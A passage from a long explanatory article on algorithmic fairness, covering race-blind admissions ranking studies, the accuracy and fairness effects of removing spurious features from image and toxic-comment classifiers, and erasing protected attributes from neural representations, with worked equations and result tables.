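The trained model did much the same. It nearly equalised the hiring rates, but it did so based on hair length, rejecting several of the best-qualified women, who had short hair and more than 12 years of experience, and hiring several less experienced men with long hair. A rule that used gender would hire the most experienced women and the most experienced men.

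Lipton and colleagues point out that better proxies for gender make it easier for such a model to equalise outcomes, which gives designers a perverse incentive to collect inputs that reveal gender but are unrelated to ability.

They also tried the method on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other inputs predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59). A standard model admitted women at 71% of the rate for men, and the equalising method could raise this only to 78%. The equalising method newly rejected 43 applicants, including five women whose applications resembled those of men, while many of the people it newly admitted were men whose applications resembled those of women. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal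 Perspective* (2020) identifies the applicant's field of interest as one of the proxies for gender. The method favoured people who wanted to study human-computer interaction, which has historically attracted more women, over people who wanted to study machine learning.

On four of five public datasets, the method kept accuracy about the same, and on three of those it also narrowed the gap between groups. On the fifth, which covers credit card default, accuracy fell from 82% to 74% and the ratio between the groups' rates moved slightly further from equality, from 88% to 85%. Lipton and colleagues didn't expect both to get worse, and noted that the method relies on an approximation that isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

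Universities can produce the same distortion without a computer. California banned racial preferences at its public universities in the late 1990s, and in 2006 UCLA redesigned admissions after protests about how few Black students it enrolled. Zitzewitz (2025), in *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*, predicted that a university under both pressures would favour applicants of every race who resembled the under-represented groups. This happened at UCLA, where the share of admitted students from those groups rose by about 3 percentage points, but most of the change in admissions was within racial groups.

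A college that pursues racial diversity without looking at race shifts weight from academic traits to social traits that stand in for race. Using data from several selective colleges, Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2006) estimated in *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action* that, in the short run, this reduces efficiency about as much as ignoring standardised test scores would.

### Removing race from a real ranking

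*Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) studied a highly selective, engineering-focused American university. The university had traditionally used test scores to decide which applications its staff should read first, but it turned to machine learning after making the tests optional during the pandemic.

The researchers trained a model on 44,293 applications from three years to predict whether the university admitted each applicant. They used it to rank the 15,540 applicants of 2022–23 and treated the top fifth as the pool that staff would read first. Then they removed 12 inputs that described race and ethnicity and repeated these steps. In the table, under-represented minorities are Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

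| | All applicants | Top pool, with race | Top pool, without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-represented minorities | 16% | 53% | 20% |
| Low-income applicants | 32% | 31% | 26% |
| First in their family to attend college | 20% | 27% | 26% |
| Admitted or put on the waiting list | 21% | 47% | 49% |

Removing race cut the minority share of the top pool by more than half. Removing the applicant's intended subject instead hardly changed that share. Removing everything applicants can't control, including race, sex, income and parents' education, reduced it to 15%.

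Among applicants in the top pool who submitted test scores, the average rose from the 97.0th percentile to the 97.8th, about the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. The share whom the university had admitted or put on its waiting list also rose slightly. Removing race therefore greatly reduced diversity but brought a very small academic gain, so it did not make the pool worse on both measures.

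Whether removing race made the ranking less fair depends on the measure of fairness. Judging from the figures, the model that used race put about 65% of minority applicants in the top pool, compared with 11% of everyone else. Without race, the shares were about 25% and 19%, so the ranking was much fairer by demographic parity. Lee and colleagues cared more about whether the ranking would help the university keep admitting a diverse class. By that standard, removing race was a clear loss, since 51% of the students the university had admitted came from under-represented minorities.

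Unlike in the simulated class, the aware model predicted the university's own past decisions. These were made when race could legally count in an applicant's favour, so the model learned to reproduce that preference. It had no data on who later earned good grades, so the study can't show whether using race would have made predictions of academic success more accurate.

Proxies can carry some of the old preference into the blind model too, and Lee and colleagues note that training on those decisions might itself break the ban on racial preferences. As a check, they trained the models to predict whether an applicant had been either admitted or waitlisted, a group whose racial make-up was much closer to that of all applicants. Removing race still lowered the minority share of the top pool.

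### Luck in the ranking

Lee and colleagues also asked how much an applicant's place in the ranking depended on chance. They retrained each model 1,000 times, each time on a different random sample of the same past applications. Suppose M models rank an applicant, M₁ of them put the applicant in the top pool, and M₀ do not. The chance that two randomly chosen models agree about that person is

1 − 2M₀M₁ / (M(M − 1))

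An applicant whom 900 of the 1,000 models put in the top pool gets a result of 0.82. The researchers called an applicant's result arbitrary if it was below 0.95, which means fewer than about 975 of the 1,000 models agreed.

| | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently in the top pool | 9% | 5% |
| Consistently outside it | 60% | 53% |
| Arbitrary | 31% | 42% |

Since the top pool always contains 20% of applicants, more than half of its places went to people whose position depended partly on the sample, even when the models used race. Without race, the share rose to about three quarters. Results became more arbitrary for white, Asian, Hispanic and multiracial applicants. They became slightly less arbitrary for Black applicants, but only because the models left them out of the pool more consistently.

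Removing race probably had this effect because race had strongly separated applicants in the old decisions. Without it, more applicants ended up close to the cut-off, where small changes in the training data can move them across it. The ranking was not necessarily worse at finding strong applicants, since a selective university has many more strong applicants than places.

### Whether the readers follow the ranking

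A low rank matters only if it affects what admissions staff do. Lee and colleagues assumed that it might, because a class can fill up before staff reach the lowest-ranked applications. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the same university that tested whether the scores sway its application readers.

The experiment covered 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The researchers built two similarly accurate models, one trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73% of applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which score to show to the staff, who didn't know which model it came from.

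When the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, from about 4.0% to 4.4%, which was not statistically significant. Larger differences between the models' scores did not consistently produce larger effects. The staff may have paid little attention to the scores or used them while discounting small differences, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

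This is reassuring about chance differences between models, but the data can't rule out an increase of about one percentage point in an applicant's chance of admission, which is roughly a quarter of the 4% admission rate. The experiment also didn't test the removal of race, because both models used it. When the models disagreed, their scores differed by about two points on average, and neither gave higher scores overall. Removing race would lower the scores of many applicants from the same groups at once, and staff might respond differently to that.

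### The case for equal treatment

Many people object to the use of race in admissions because they believe a university should judge two applicants with identical records identically, whatever their race. No simulation can settle that objection. A race-aware model breaks this rule even when it is more accurate on average, because it adjusts individuals' scores based on how other members of their group have done.

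An accurate model can also harm a disadvantaged group. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a university where a hostile atmosphere lowers women's grades. A model trained on those grades would predict worse results for women, and with gender as an input, it could do so for every woman who applied. As with the loans, an accurate forecast would then harm people because of unfairness they did not cause.

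In June 2023, the US Supreme Court adopted the principle of equal treatment in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* and a companion case against the University of North Carolina. It ruled that race-conscious admissions programmes violate the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. Gupta's *California's long-standing affirmative action ban hints at what's to come* reported that the ruling covers private as well as public universities. The majority wrote that "eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it". The New York Post opinion piece *Why the End of Affirmative Action Is Good for Black Science Students* (2023) quoted this line and argued that the ruling could increase the number of minority graduates who reach top jobs.

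Selective colleges were less likely to admit Asian American applicants than white applicants with comparable records, and this was part of the public argument. *The Disparate Impacts of College Admissions Policies on Asian American Applicants* (2023) points out that this issue is separate from preferences for under-represented groups. In theory, a college could give those preferences and still admit Asian American and white applicants with similar records at the same rate.

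Opponents of racial preferences also distrust many of the policies that replace them. The Manhattan Institute (2023) objected that universities often design supposedly race-neutral policies to preserve their previous racial balance. The hair-length example supports part of this complaint, because using proxies to reach a racial target means treating people differently for traits that may be unrelated to merit.

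### Predicting and preferring

An admissions office can use race to estimate how well an applicant will do, or to decide how much it wants to admit someone with a given estimate. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) separates these uses in a mathematical model. In the model, a school that cares only about academic merit uses group membership to estimate each applicant's skill, then admits those with the highest estimates regardless of group. A school that also wants diversity makes the same estimates, but ranks each group separately and admits the best from each.

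The simulated college with the aware model used race both to predict applicants' performance and to select from separate lists. If it had used race only for prediction and put everyone on a single list, it might have admitted fewer Black students than a college that ignored race, because the model could have lowered their scores as a group. The gain in diversity required both accurate ranking within each group and selection from separate lists. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, concluded more generally that a preference for fairness should change how a decision-maker uses a prediction but not the prediction itself.

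This distinction may not matter legally. Even before 2023, the Supreme Court allowed universities to consider race only to promote diversity, and Kleinberg and colleagues were unsure whether an algorithm could use it to improve a forecast. Kim (2022) argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that using race to remove bias from a model is not automatically affirmative action, and that courts should first ask whether a particular method discriminates at all. Lee and colleagues interpret the 2023 ruling as requiring universities to remove race from their ranking models, which would also prevent its use for prediction.

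Universities can still collect better information to interpret an applicant's record, such as which courses their school offered. This could correct some of the misranking without using race, but it may not preserve diversity. Gupta reports that race-neutral policies in California fell far short of that goal. After the 2023 ruling, many selective colleges, but not all, enrolled fewer students from under-represented minorities, according to early results reported by Lee and colleagues.

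## Image and comment classifiers with a misleading feature removed

In most of the cases so far, race or gender gave a model information that its other inputs lacked, so leaving it out made some predictions worse. Image and comment classifiers, by contrast, often rely on features that shouldn't matter, such as the background of a photograph when identifying a bird, or a mention of Muslims when deciding whether a comment is abusive. Researchers call a feature spurious if it correlates with the target in the training data but does not determine it.

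A misleading feature can be removed by masking an image's background or deleting identity words from a comment. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, proved that removing such a feature can make a model less accurate even when the feature adds no information, and that it can harm some groups while helping others.

The Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work mentions two older explanations for such losses. The remaining inputs may be too noisy, as when a blurred object is hard to identify without its background, or the removal may destroy something useful, as when hiding the person in a sports photograph also hides the barbell. Khani and Liang ruled out both by assuming that the remaining inputs determine the target exactly and that removing the spurious feature leaves them intact. In their setting, the losses come from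 a shortage of training data.

### The smallest weights that fit the data

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If it has more weights than training examples, many different sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, and the training procedure determines which set the model learns. Neural networks often have far more weights than examples. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the minimum-norm solution, which is the set with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard procedure of adjusting weights in small steps, tends towards this solution in simple linear models.

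Their smallest example has two inputs, z₁ and z₂, a target y and a spurious feature s:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + αz₂

Here α is a fixed number. The training set contains one example, with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so y = 2 and s = 1. It contains no information about how z₂ affects the target.

Without s, the model needs a weight of 2 on z₁ to fit the example. Any weight on z₂ other than 0 would only increase the sum of squares, so the model learns the weights (2, 0), whose squares add up to 4. With s, the weights on z₁ and s only have to add up to 2. Setting both to 1 brings the sum of squares down to 2, so the model predicts z₁ + s. Substituting the formula for s gives

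z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂

The model with s therefore behaves as if it had given z₂ a weight of α. The correct weight is 2, so the weight is off by |α − 2| with s and by 2 without it. Removing s raises the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. For example, if α is 1 and a new case has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 3, the true value is 8, and the model predicts 5 with s and 2 without it. If α is −1, the model with s predicts −1 for the same case, so removing s reduces the error.

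A third input shows how groups can fare differently. Let y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, with one training example in which only z₁ differs from zero. The model with s behaves as if its weights were (2, 2, −2), and the model without s learns (2, 0, 0). Removing s therefore makes predictions worse for a group whose members differ mainly in z₂, and better for a group whose members differ mainly in z₃. (The paper's prose swaps the two groups, but its formulas imply this result.)

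### When removal raises the error

The general rule follows from the same reasoning. For any new case, let u be the part of the target that depends on directions the training data never covered, and let v be the corresponding part of the spurious feature. In the two-input example, u = 2z₂ and v = αz₂. The model without s treats u as zero, so its error is u. The model with s gives the feature some weight w, so its error is u − wv. Removing s raises the average squared error when

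average of (u − wv)² < average of u²

which simplifies to

w² × average of v² < 2w × average of uv

With w = 1, as in the example, this becomes α² < 4α, which is true for α between 0 and 4.

In words, the spurious feature and the target must be related in the same direction in the unfamiliar part of the data as in the familiar part, and the model must give the feature at most twice the weight that would have been best for the unfamiliar part. The averages can cover everyone or a single group, which is why removing the feature can help one group and harm another.

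Khani and Liang also give a formula for the weight:

w = θᵀΠβ / (1 + βᵀΠβ)

Here θ and β are the lists of true weights that produce y and s from the inputs, and Π keeps only the directions that the training data cover. The weight w therefore depends on those directions, but the benefit or harm of removal depends on the directions the data don't cover, so a designer can't tell from the labelled training examples alone whether removal will help.

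### Balanced data and unrelated inputs

A common precaution is to balance the training data so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the target. For a comment filter, this could mean adding harmless comments that mention gay people until comments that mention them are no more likely to be toxic than others. Khani and Liang proved that balancing the data doesn't determine whether removing the feature will help or hurt.

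One of the paper's examples has four inputs, with y = z₁ + z₃ and s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The two training examples are (1, 0, 0, 0), where y = 1, and (0, 1, 0, 0), where y = 0. Since s = 1 in both, s provides no information about y, but the minimum-norm model still gives it a weight of 1/3. The first pair of test cases below comes from the paper, and the second is an added illustration of the opposite result.

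| Test case | s | True y | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A: (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Pair A: (0, 2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Pair B: (0, 0, 1, −2) | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Pair B: (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing s improves the predictions for pair A and worsens them for pair B. Since s and y have the same values in both pairs and in the training data, no statistic relating s to y could distinguish the two situations.

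Removing a spurious feature can raise the error even when the feature and the target depend on entirely different inputs, such as the two halves of a picture, because unrelated inputs can happen to vary together in a small training set. Khani and Liang found that removal never raises the error if the inputs in the test data are also uncorrelated and equally variable. Any overlap between y and s in the familiar directions then implies an equal and opposite overlap in the unfamiliar ones, so relying on s can only increase the model's error. Photographs don't meet this condition, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

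### Digits, lipstick and toxic comments

Khani and Liang then ran three experiments on less tidy data, repeating each 50 times. In the first, they trained a small neural network to identify the left digit in pairs of handwritten digits. The network also received the correct label of the right digit, which matched the left digit in 90% of pairs.

The second used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A similar network predicted whether a person wore lipstick, and the spurious feature was a separate input recording whether the person wore earrings. Removing that input left any visible earrings in the photograph. Both networks learned from only 1,000 labelled examples.

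| | Share of cases | Accuracy with the feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: all pairs | 100% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Digits match | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Digits differ | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% |
| Lipstick: all people | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
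| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

In both experiments, overall accuracy fell slightly while the group with the lowest accuracy gained a great deal, so removing the feature traded accuracy for fairness rather than reducing both. If we treat earring wearers as the protected group, removing the feature also brought the lipstick model closer to equalised odds. The gap in false positive rates between people with and without earrings fell from 52 percentage points to 23, and the gap in false negative rates fell from 15 points to 1. Some of this came from doing worse on people with earrings, since the model missed 16% of the lipstick wearers among them, up from 5%.

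The third experiment used Wikipedia comments that people had rated as toxic or not. The researchers replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay", "Chinese" and "male", with a placeholder. With 500 labelled comments for training, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. The largest difference in accuracy between identity terms shrank from 70.1 points to 28.4 among toxic comments, and from 20.5 points to 1.8 among harmless ones.

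The changes were largest for comments containing the word "gay". Accuracy rose by 19 points on the harmless ones but fell by 40 points on the toxic ones. A website using the edited model would delete fewer harmless comments by or about gay people but leave up many more insults aimed at them. Differences between identity terms narrowed overall, so this was also a trade-off.

The harm from removing the feature depends on how much labelled data there is. In the digit experiment, the difference between the two models shrank as the researchers added labelled examples. This fits the theory, because a larger training set leaves fewer directions in which the data don't constrain the model.

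### When removing one feature strengthens another

Many datasets contain several spurious features. Khani and Liang gave the lipstick model hair colour and earrings as separate inputs, then removed hair colour. (A table in the paper labels these features inconsistently, so the names here follow the paper's main text.) The last row below is for the model with neither input.

| Separate inputs | All people | Neither | Earrings only | Lipstick only | Both |
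|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour and earrings | 83.9% | 85.0% | 37.0% | 81.8% | 94.2% |
| Earrings | 83.5% | 85.4% | 33.3% | 79.6% | 95.0% |
| None | 82.5% | 82.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% | 84.1% |

Removing hair colour lowered overall accuracy from 83.9% to 83.5%, and accuracy in the worst-off group, people wearing earrings but no lipstick, from 37.0% to 33.3%. It also widened the gaps between people with and without earrings, from 48 to 52 percentage points in false positive rate and from 12 to 15 points in false negative rate. These changes are small but larger than the reported variation between training runs. Most of the drop in overall accuracy came from people wearing lipstick but no earrings, who make up over a quarter of the data.

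The model did worse without hair colour because it relied more on earrings. Khani and Liang tested this by checking whether each prediction stayed the same when the earrings input changed. Accuracy under this test was 15.4 points lower than normal when the model had access to hair colour and 16.8 points lower when it didn't.

Another of their examples shows why this happens. It has three inputs and two spurious features:

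y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃

s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂

s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and the other inputs at zero, so y = 2 and both spurious features equal 1. To fit this example, the weights on z₁, s₁ and s₂ must add up to 2, and the smallest sum of squares comes from giving each a weight of 2/3. Substituting the formulas for s₁ and s₂ gives the prediction 2z₁ − 2z₂ − 2z₃. If the designer removes s₂, the weights on z₁ and s₁ alone must add up to 2. The weight on s₁ then rises from 2/3 to 1, and the prediction becomes 2z₁ − 3z₂.

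Suppose that z₂ is 1 or −1 for everyone in one group and zero for everyone in a second group, while z₃ is zero for the first group and 1 or −1 for the second. With both spurious features, every prediction is off by 4, a squared error of 16. Removing s₂ raises the squared error to 25 in the first group and lowers it to 4 in the second, so the gap between the groups grows from 0 to 21. If the first group makes up more than four sevenths of the population, the average error also rises. In the lipstick model, earrings correspond to s₁ and hair colour to s₂.

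In the lipstick experiment, removing both features instead of one would have avoided the loss of fairness. The model with neither feature was 1.4 points less accurate overall than the model with both, but accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 37.0% to 59.1%. Removing only the feature that someone happened to notice may be worse than removing nothing.

### The same shift in larger networks

Khani and Liang used small networks and little data, but the same problem appears in larger networks. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures. The task is to decide whether a car is a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the car's type in 95% of the training pictures.

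The researchers trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with four methods that counter a known spurious feature, mostly by reweighting or resampling the training pictures. When the methods had labels for the background but not for the object, accuracy on the usual mix of pictures fell from 97.8% to between 92.6% and 97.4%. A misleading background then lowered accuracy less than before or not at all. But a misleading object lowered accuracy by 13.6 to 36.4 points, compared with 11.3 points for the ordinary network.

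By that last measure, all four methods caused a double loss. By worst-group accuracy, they caused a trade-off, because accuracy rose from about 29% to between 38% and 70% on the hardest pictures, where both background and object are misleading. When the methods had labels for both features, they reduced the penalty for each.

*MiMu* (2025) describes the reverse shift, in which the model relied less on a misleading background when the training pictures also contained a watermark than when the background was the only spurious feature.

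In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) used a simplified linear model to work out which groups lose accuracy when a feature's influence is removed. Each feature adds its strength to a total when it is helpful and subtracts it when it misleads, and the model is right if the total is positive. Suppose, for illustration, that the object has a strength of 3, the background 2 and a watermark 4. If the background is helpful and the watermark misleads, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the model is right. Removing the background's influence leaves 3 − 4 = −1, and the model is wrong. If both mislead, removing the background's influence improves the total from −3 to −1, but the model is still wrong.

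Alavi proved that in this model removing a feature never lowers accuracy in the worst-off group, although it can lower accuracy in others. Tests with a ResNet-50 on bird photographs fitted this pattern:

| Feature randomised in training | Only watermark misleads | Only background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |

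Randomising both raised the worst group to 98.2%.

The theorem and the lipstick experiment, where the worst-off group lost accuracy, seem to conflict because their assumptions differ. In Alavi's model, removing one feature leaves the relative strengths of the others unchanged, whereas in Khani and Liang's, the remaining spurious features gain weight because the classifier must fit a small training set without the removed one. The lipstick groups also aren't split by hair colour, so each includes both people whose hair colour helped the classifier and people whose hair colour misled it.

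Masking part of an image can have much larger effects. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, tested masking on eight benchmarks with versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Masking raised worst-group accuracy by up to 82.5% of its original value on some benchmarks and reduced it by up to 100%, to zero, on others. It also caused the largest loss of average accuracy of any method they tested, so worst-group and average accuracy probably both fell on some benchmarks. They traced the instability to whether CLIP matched the text more closely to the background than to the object. A score based on that comparison predicted the direction of the effect better than chance and requires no labels.

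### Recovering the lost accuracy

The losses in Khani and Liang's theory come from gaps in the training data, so more varied data should reduce them. Labelled examples are expensive, but unlabelled photographs and comments are plentiful, and Khani and Liang used them in a method called robust self-training. The designer first trains a model that uses the spurious feature on the labelled examples, then has it predict labels for a large set of unlabelled examples. Finally, the designer trains a new model without the feature on both sets.

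In the two-input example, the model with s would label new cases as 2z₁ + αz₂. A model trained on those labels would learn the weights (2, α) and make the same predictions as the model with s, but nobody could change them by tampering with s.

| Accuracy | With the feature | Without it | After self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: all pairs | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Digits differ | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
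| Lipstick: all people | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Earrings only | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Toxic comments: all | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

Self-training worked best on the lipstick task, where it recovered most of the lost accuracy while the worst-off group kept nearly all of its gain. The theory doesn't explain this, since it implies that the new model should copy the old one's mistakes as well as its correct predictions. The digit result fits the theory better. Overall accuracy recovered fully, but pairs with different digits lost about 70% of the accuracy they had gained from the removal.

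On the comments, self-training recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang examined the errors and found that some comments are toxic when they name one group but not when they name another, so deleting the name removes information needed to classify them. They also found that some labels were prejudiced. For example, raters had marked a comment as toxic for saying that a user "is gay". A model that stops reproducing such labels loses measured accuracy, although its answers may be better.

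### Reducing reliance without deleting words

If identity words sometimes matter, it may be better to keep them and discourage the model from relying on them. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested this on hate speech detection. They added a penalty to the training objective:

error on the task + k × (average reliance on identity words)

One of several measures of reliance was how strongly the prediction responded to small changes in a word's internal representation. The number k sets the strength of the penalty.

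The penalty consistently narrowed gaps in false negative rates between groups defined by race, gender or religion, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. One version made the model more accurate while narrowing the gender gaps in both accuracy and false negative rates. The results held for several language models and for a second set of comments.

Dimanov and colleagues had earlier found that suppressing sensitive features can damage both accuracy and fairness. Wang and colleagues attribute their different result to how they chose k. Dimanov's team chose it for accuracy alone, whereas Wang's team chose the value that best balanced accuracy and fairness on a separate set of comments. If Wang and colleagues are right, whether such a penalty damages accuracy and fairness depends partly on how a routine setting is chosen.

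The results don't show that the penalty is better than deleting the words, because the researchers didn't compare the two. They also chose a separate model for each fairness measure, so a single model might not achieve all of the improvements. In these tests they penalised reliance on only one type of identity at a time, and the model may have begun to rely more on another.

Methods that aim to make identity words irrelevant can still make a classifier less accurate and less fair. Wang and colleagues also tried counterfactual data augmentation on BERT, a language model often used to classify text. This method adds copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped, so that a comment about Black people and the same comment about white people have the same label. As intended, swapping the race named in a comment then changed the model's predictions 84% less than before. But accuracy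 on comments mentioning race fell from 78.4% to 76.8%. The gap in false negative rates between comments about Black people and comments about white people grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points, and the gap in false positive rates grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points. For religion, the same method lowered accuracy by about a point and narrowed the gaps.

Another option is to retrain only the network's last layer, which combines its features into an answer, on data balanced across groups. *UNMASK* (2026) compared this with other corrections on a large collection of online comments. Without correction, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 59.0%. Erasing ten spurious features from its internal representation raised this to 65.5%, and retraining the last layer raised it to 70.7%.

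*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) suggests why retraining the last layer works. In experiments with small networks, separate parts of the network learned the real signal and the spurious feature, so retraining could give more weight to the part that had learned the signal.

In one of Alavi's tests, the spurious feature is gender itself. The task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, and the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy was 44.8%. Alavi used AI-generated edits to vary whatever the network seemed to be relying on, but worst-group accuracy was then 42.8%, a difference within chance variation. In one run an automatic check rejected the edit that changed gender, and the other two runs kept no edits. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to 89.9%, but it required gender labels, and the method needs labels for every feature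 that matters. It was also one of the four methods in the UrbanCars test, where, with labels for the background alone, it too made the network more dependent on the object beside the car.

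## Erasing a protected attribute from a neural network's representation

The lipstick model received earrings and hair colour as separate inputs, so removing one of them meant deleting a number. But a neural network that processes photographs or biographies spreads gender across many internal features, some of which also carry information that the task needs. Khani and Liang found losses even when a spurious feature was removed cleanly, which is rarely possible when erasing an attribute from a representation.

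### Adversaries and projections

Adversarial training uses three connected parts. An encoder turns the input into a representation, a classifier predicts the target from it, and an adversary predicts the protected attribute from the same representation. At each step, training adjusts the adversary to make better predictions, and adjusts the encoder to lower

(classifier's error) − λ × (adversary's error)

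The encoder learns to keep features that help the classifier and drop those that help the adversary predict the protected attribute. The number λ controls how strongly the encoder is penalized for helping the adversary. A common way to train the encoder is gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the adversary's gradient when it reaches the encoder. Ideally, the adversary does no better than guessing by the end of training, when the designer discards it.

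Null-space projection works on a finished network. The designer fits a linear probe, which predicts the attribute from a weighted sum of the internal features. If w is the list of weights and z is a person's representation, the designer replaces z with

z − (w·z / w·w) × w

where w·z means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The probe now gives everyone the same score. A new probe may still find the attribute in another direction, so the designer fits one to the altered representations, projects again, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing.

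### A limit set by base rates

If erasure succeeds completely, the classifier flags both groups at the same rate, as it would with decorrelated inputs. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that any classifier with this property satisfies

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ difference in base rates

With base rates of 20% and 50%, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. This holds even with more data or a better training method, and even if the original inputs allowed perfect prediction.

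If the outcome occurs for a share p of a group and the classifier flags a share q, the classifier must be wrong about at least |p − q| of the group, because each mistake changes the number of people flagged by only one. Under demographic parity, q is the same in both groups. With outcome rates of 20% and 50%, the two groups' error rates therefore sum to at least |20% − q| + |50% − q|, which is at least 30 percentage points for any q.

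The bound doesn't determine how the errors are divided between the groups. Flagging 35% of each group could produce a 15% error rate in both. Flagging 50% of each could produce no errors in the second group and a 30% error rate in the first. If the first group makes up a tenth of the population, the overall error rate in the second case is only 3%, so training that counts everyone equally will favour that solution. The classifier would meet parity, but someone who judged fairness by error rates would find it both less accurate and less fair than the perfect predictor.

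When erasure is partial, the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates falls by the size of the remaining parity gap. Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on the Adult income data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women were high earners.

| Pressure (λ) | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Gap between error rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
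| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

Raising λ to 5 removed most of the parity gap and added less than one point of error, which was worthwhile for anyone who wanted parity. Increasing λ tenfold from there added another 3.5 points of error and slightly widened the gap between the groups' error rates. The bound explains little of this loss. Its lower limit on the sum of the two groups' error rates is at most 19.7 points here, and the ordinary network's rates already summed to 27.5. The large λ probably damaged features that the classifier needed.

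Zhao and Gordon also proved that making the groups' representations similar brings their error rates close together when the same rule works nearly equally well for both groups and the outcomes contain little noise. Erasure should therefore work better when the same input predicts the same outcome in both groups.

### Why a probe finds more than the attribute

*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a loan applicant who has worked as a nurse. The job suggests that the applicant is a woman, but the bank also needs the employment history to judge the application. Removing every clue to gender would remove that history too.

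Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this damage can occur even when the representation has separate features for gender and employment, and the gender features alone predict gender perfectly. Their proof assumes that training places the probe's boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

Suppose each person has a profession feature and a gender feature, and the people nearest the boundary are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A probe that uses only gender puts its boundary at a distance of 1 from them. A probe that weights both features equally puts it about 1.41 away, so training favors that probe. Profession and gender need to be correlated only among the people near the boundary for this to happen.

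Now suppose the probe gives profession a weight of 1 and gender a weight of 2. Projection turns the profession feature m and the gender feature g into

new profession feature = 0.8m − 0.4g

new gender feature = 0.2g − 0.4m

Before the projection, the classifier accepted everyone with m above 0, regardless of gender. Afterwards, it accepts people for whom 0.8m − 0.4g is above 0. If two people both have a profession score m of 0.4, it now rejects the one with g = 1, whose result is −0.08, and accepts the one with g = −1, whose result is 0.72. A single projection has made a fair classifier unfair and less accurate. More projections won't fix this, because the new gender feature is −0.5 times the new profession feature. Only one direction is left, and removing it would leave the classifier with no information.

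Adversarial training has a related weakness. The encoder can keep part of the gender feature because it helps the classifier, even when the adversary predicts gender no more accurately than it would if the feature were gone. Chance-level accuracy by the adversary is therefore weak evidence that erasure has worked.

Kumar and colleagues tested both procedures on four text datasets.

| Dataset | Task | What to erase |
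|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Decide whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Decide whether a tweet mentions another user | The author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Decide whether a tweet is positive or negative | The author's race |
| Synthetic-Text | Decide whether a sentence contains a number word | Sentence length |

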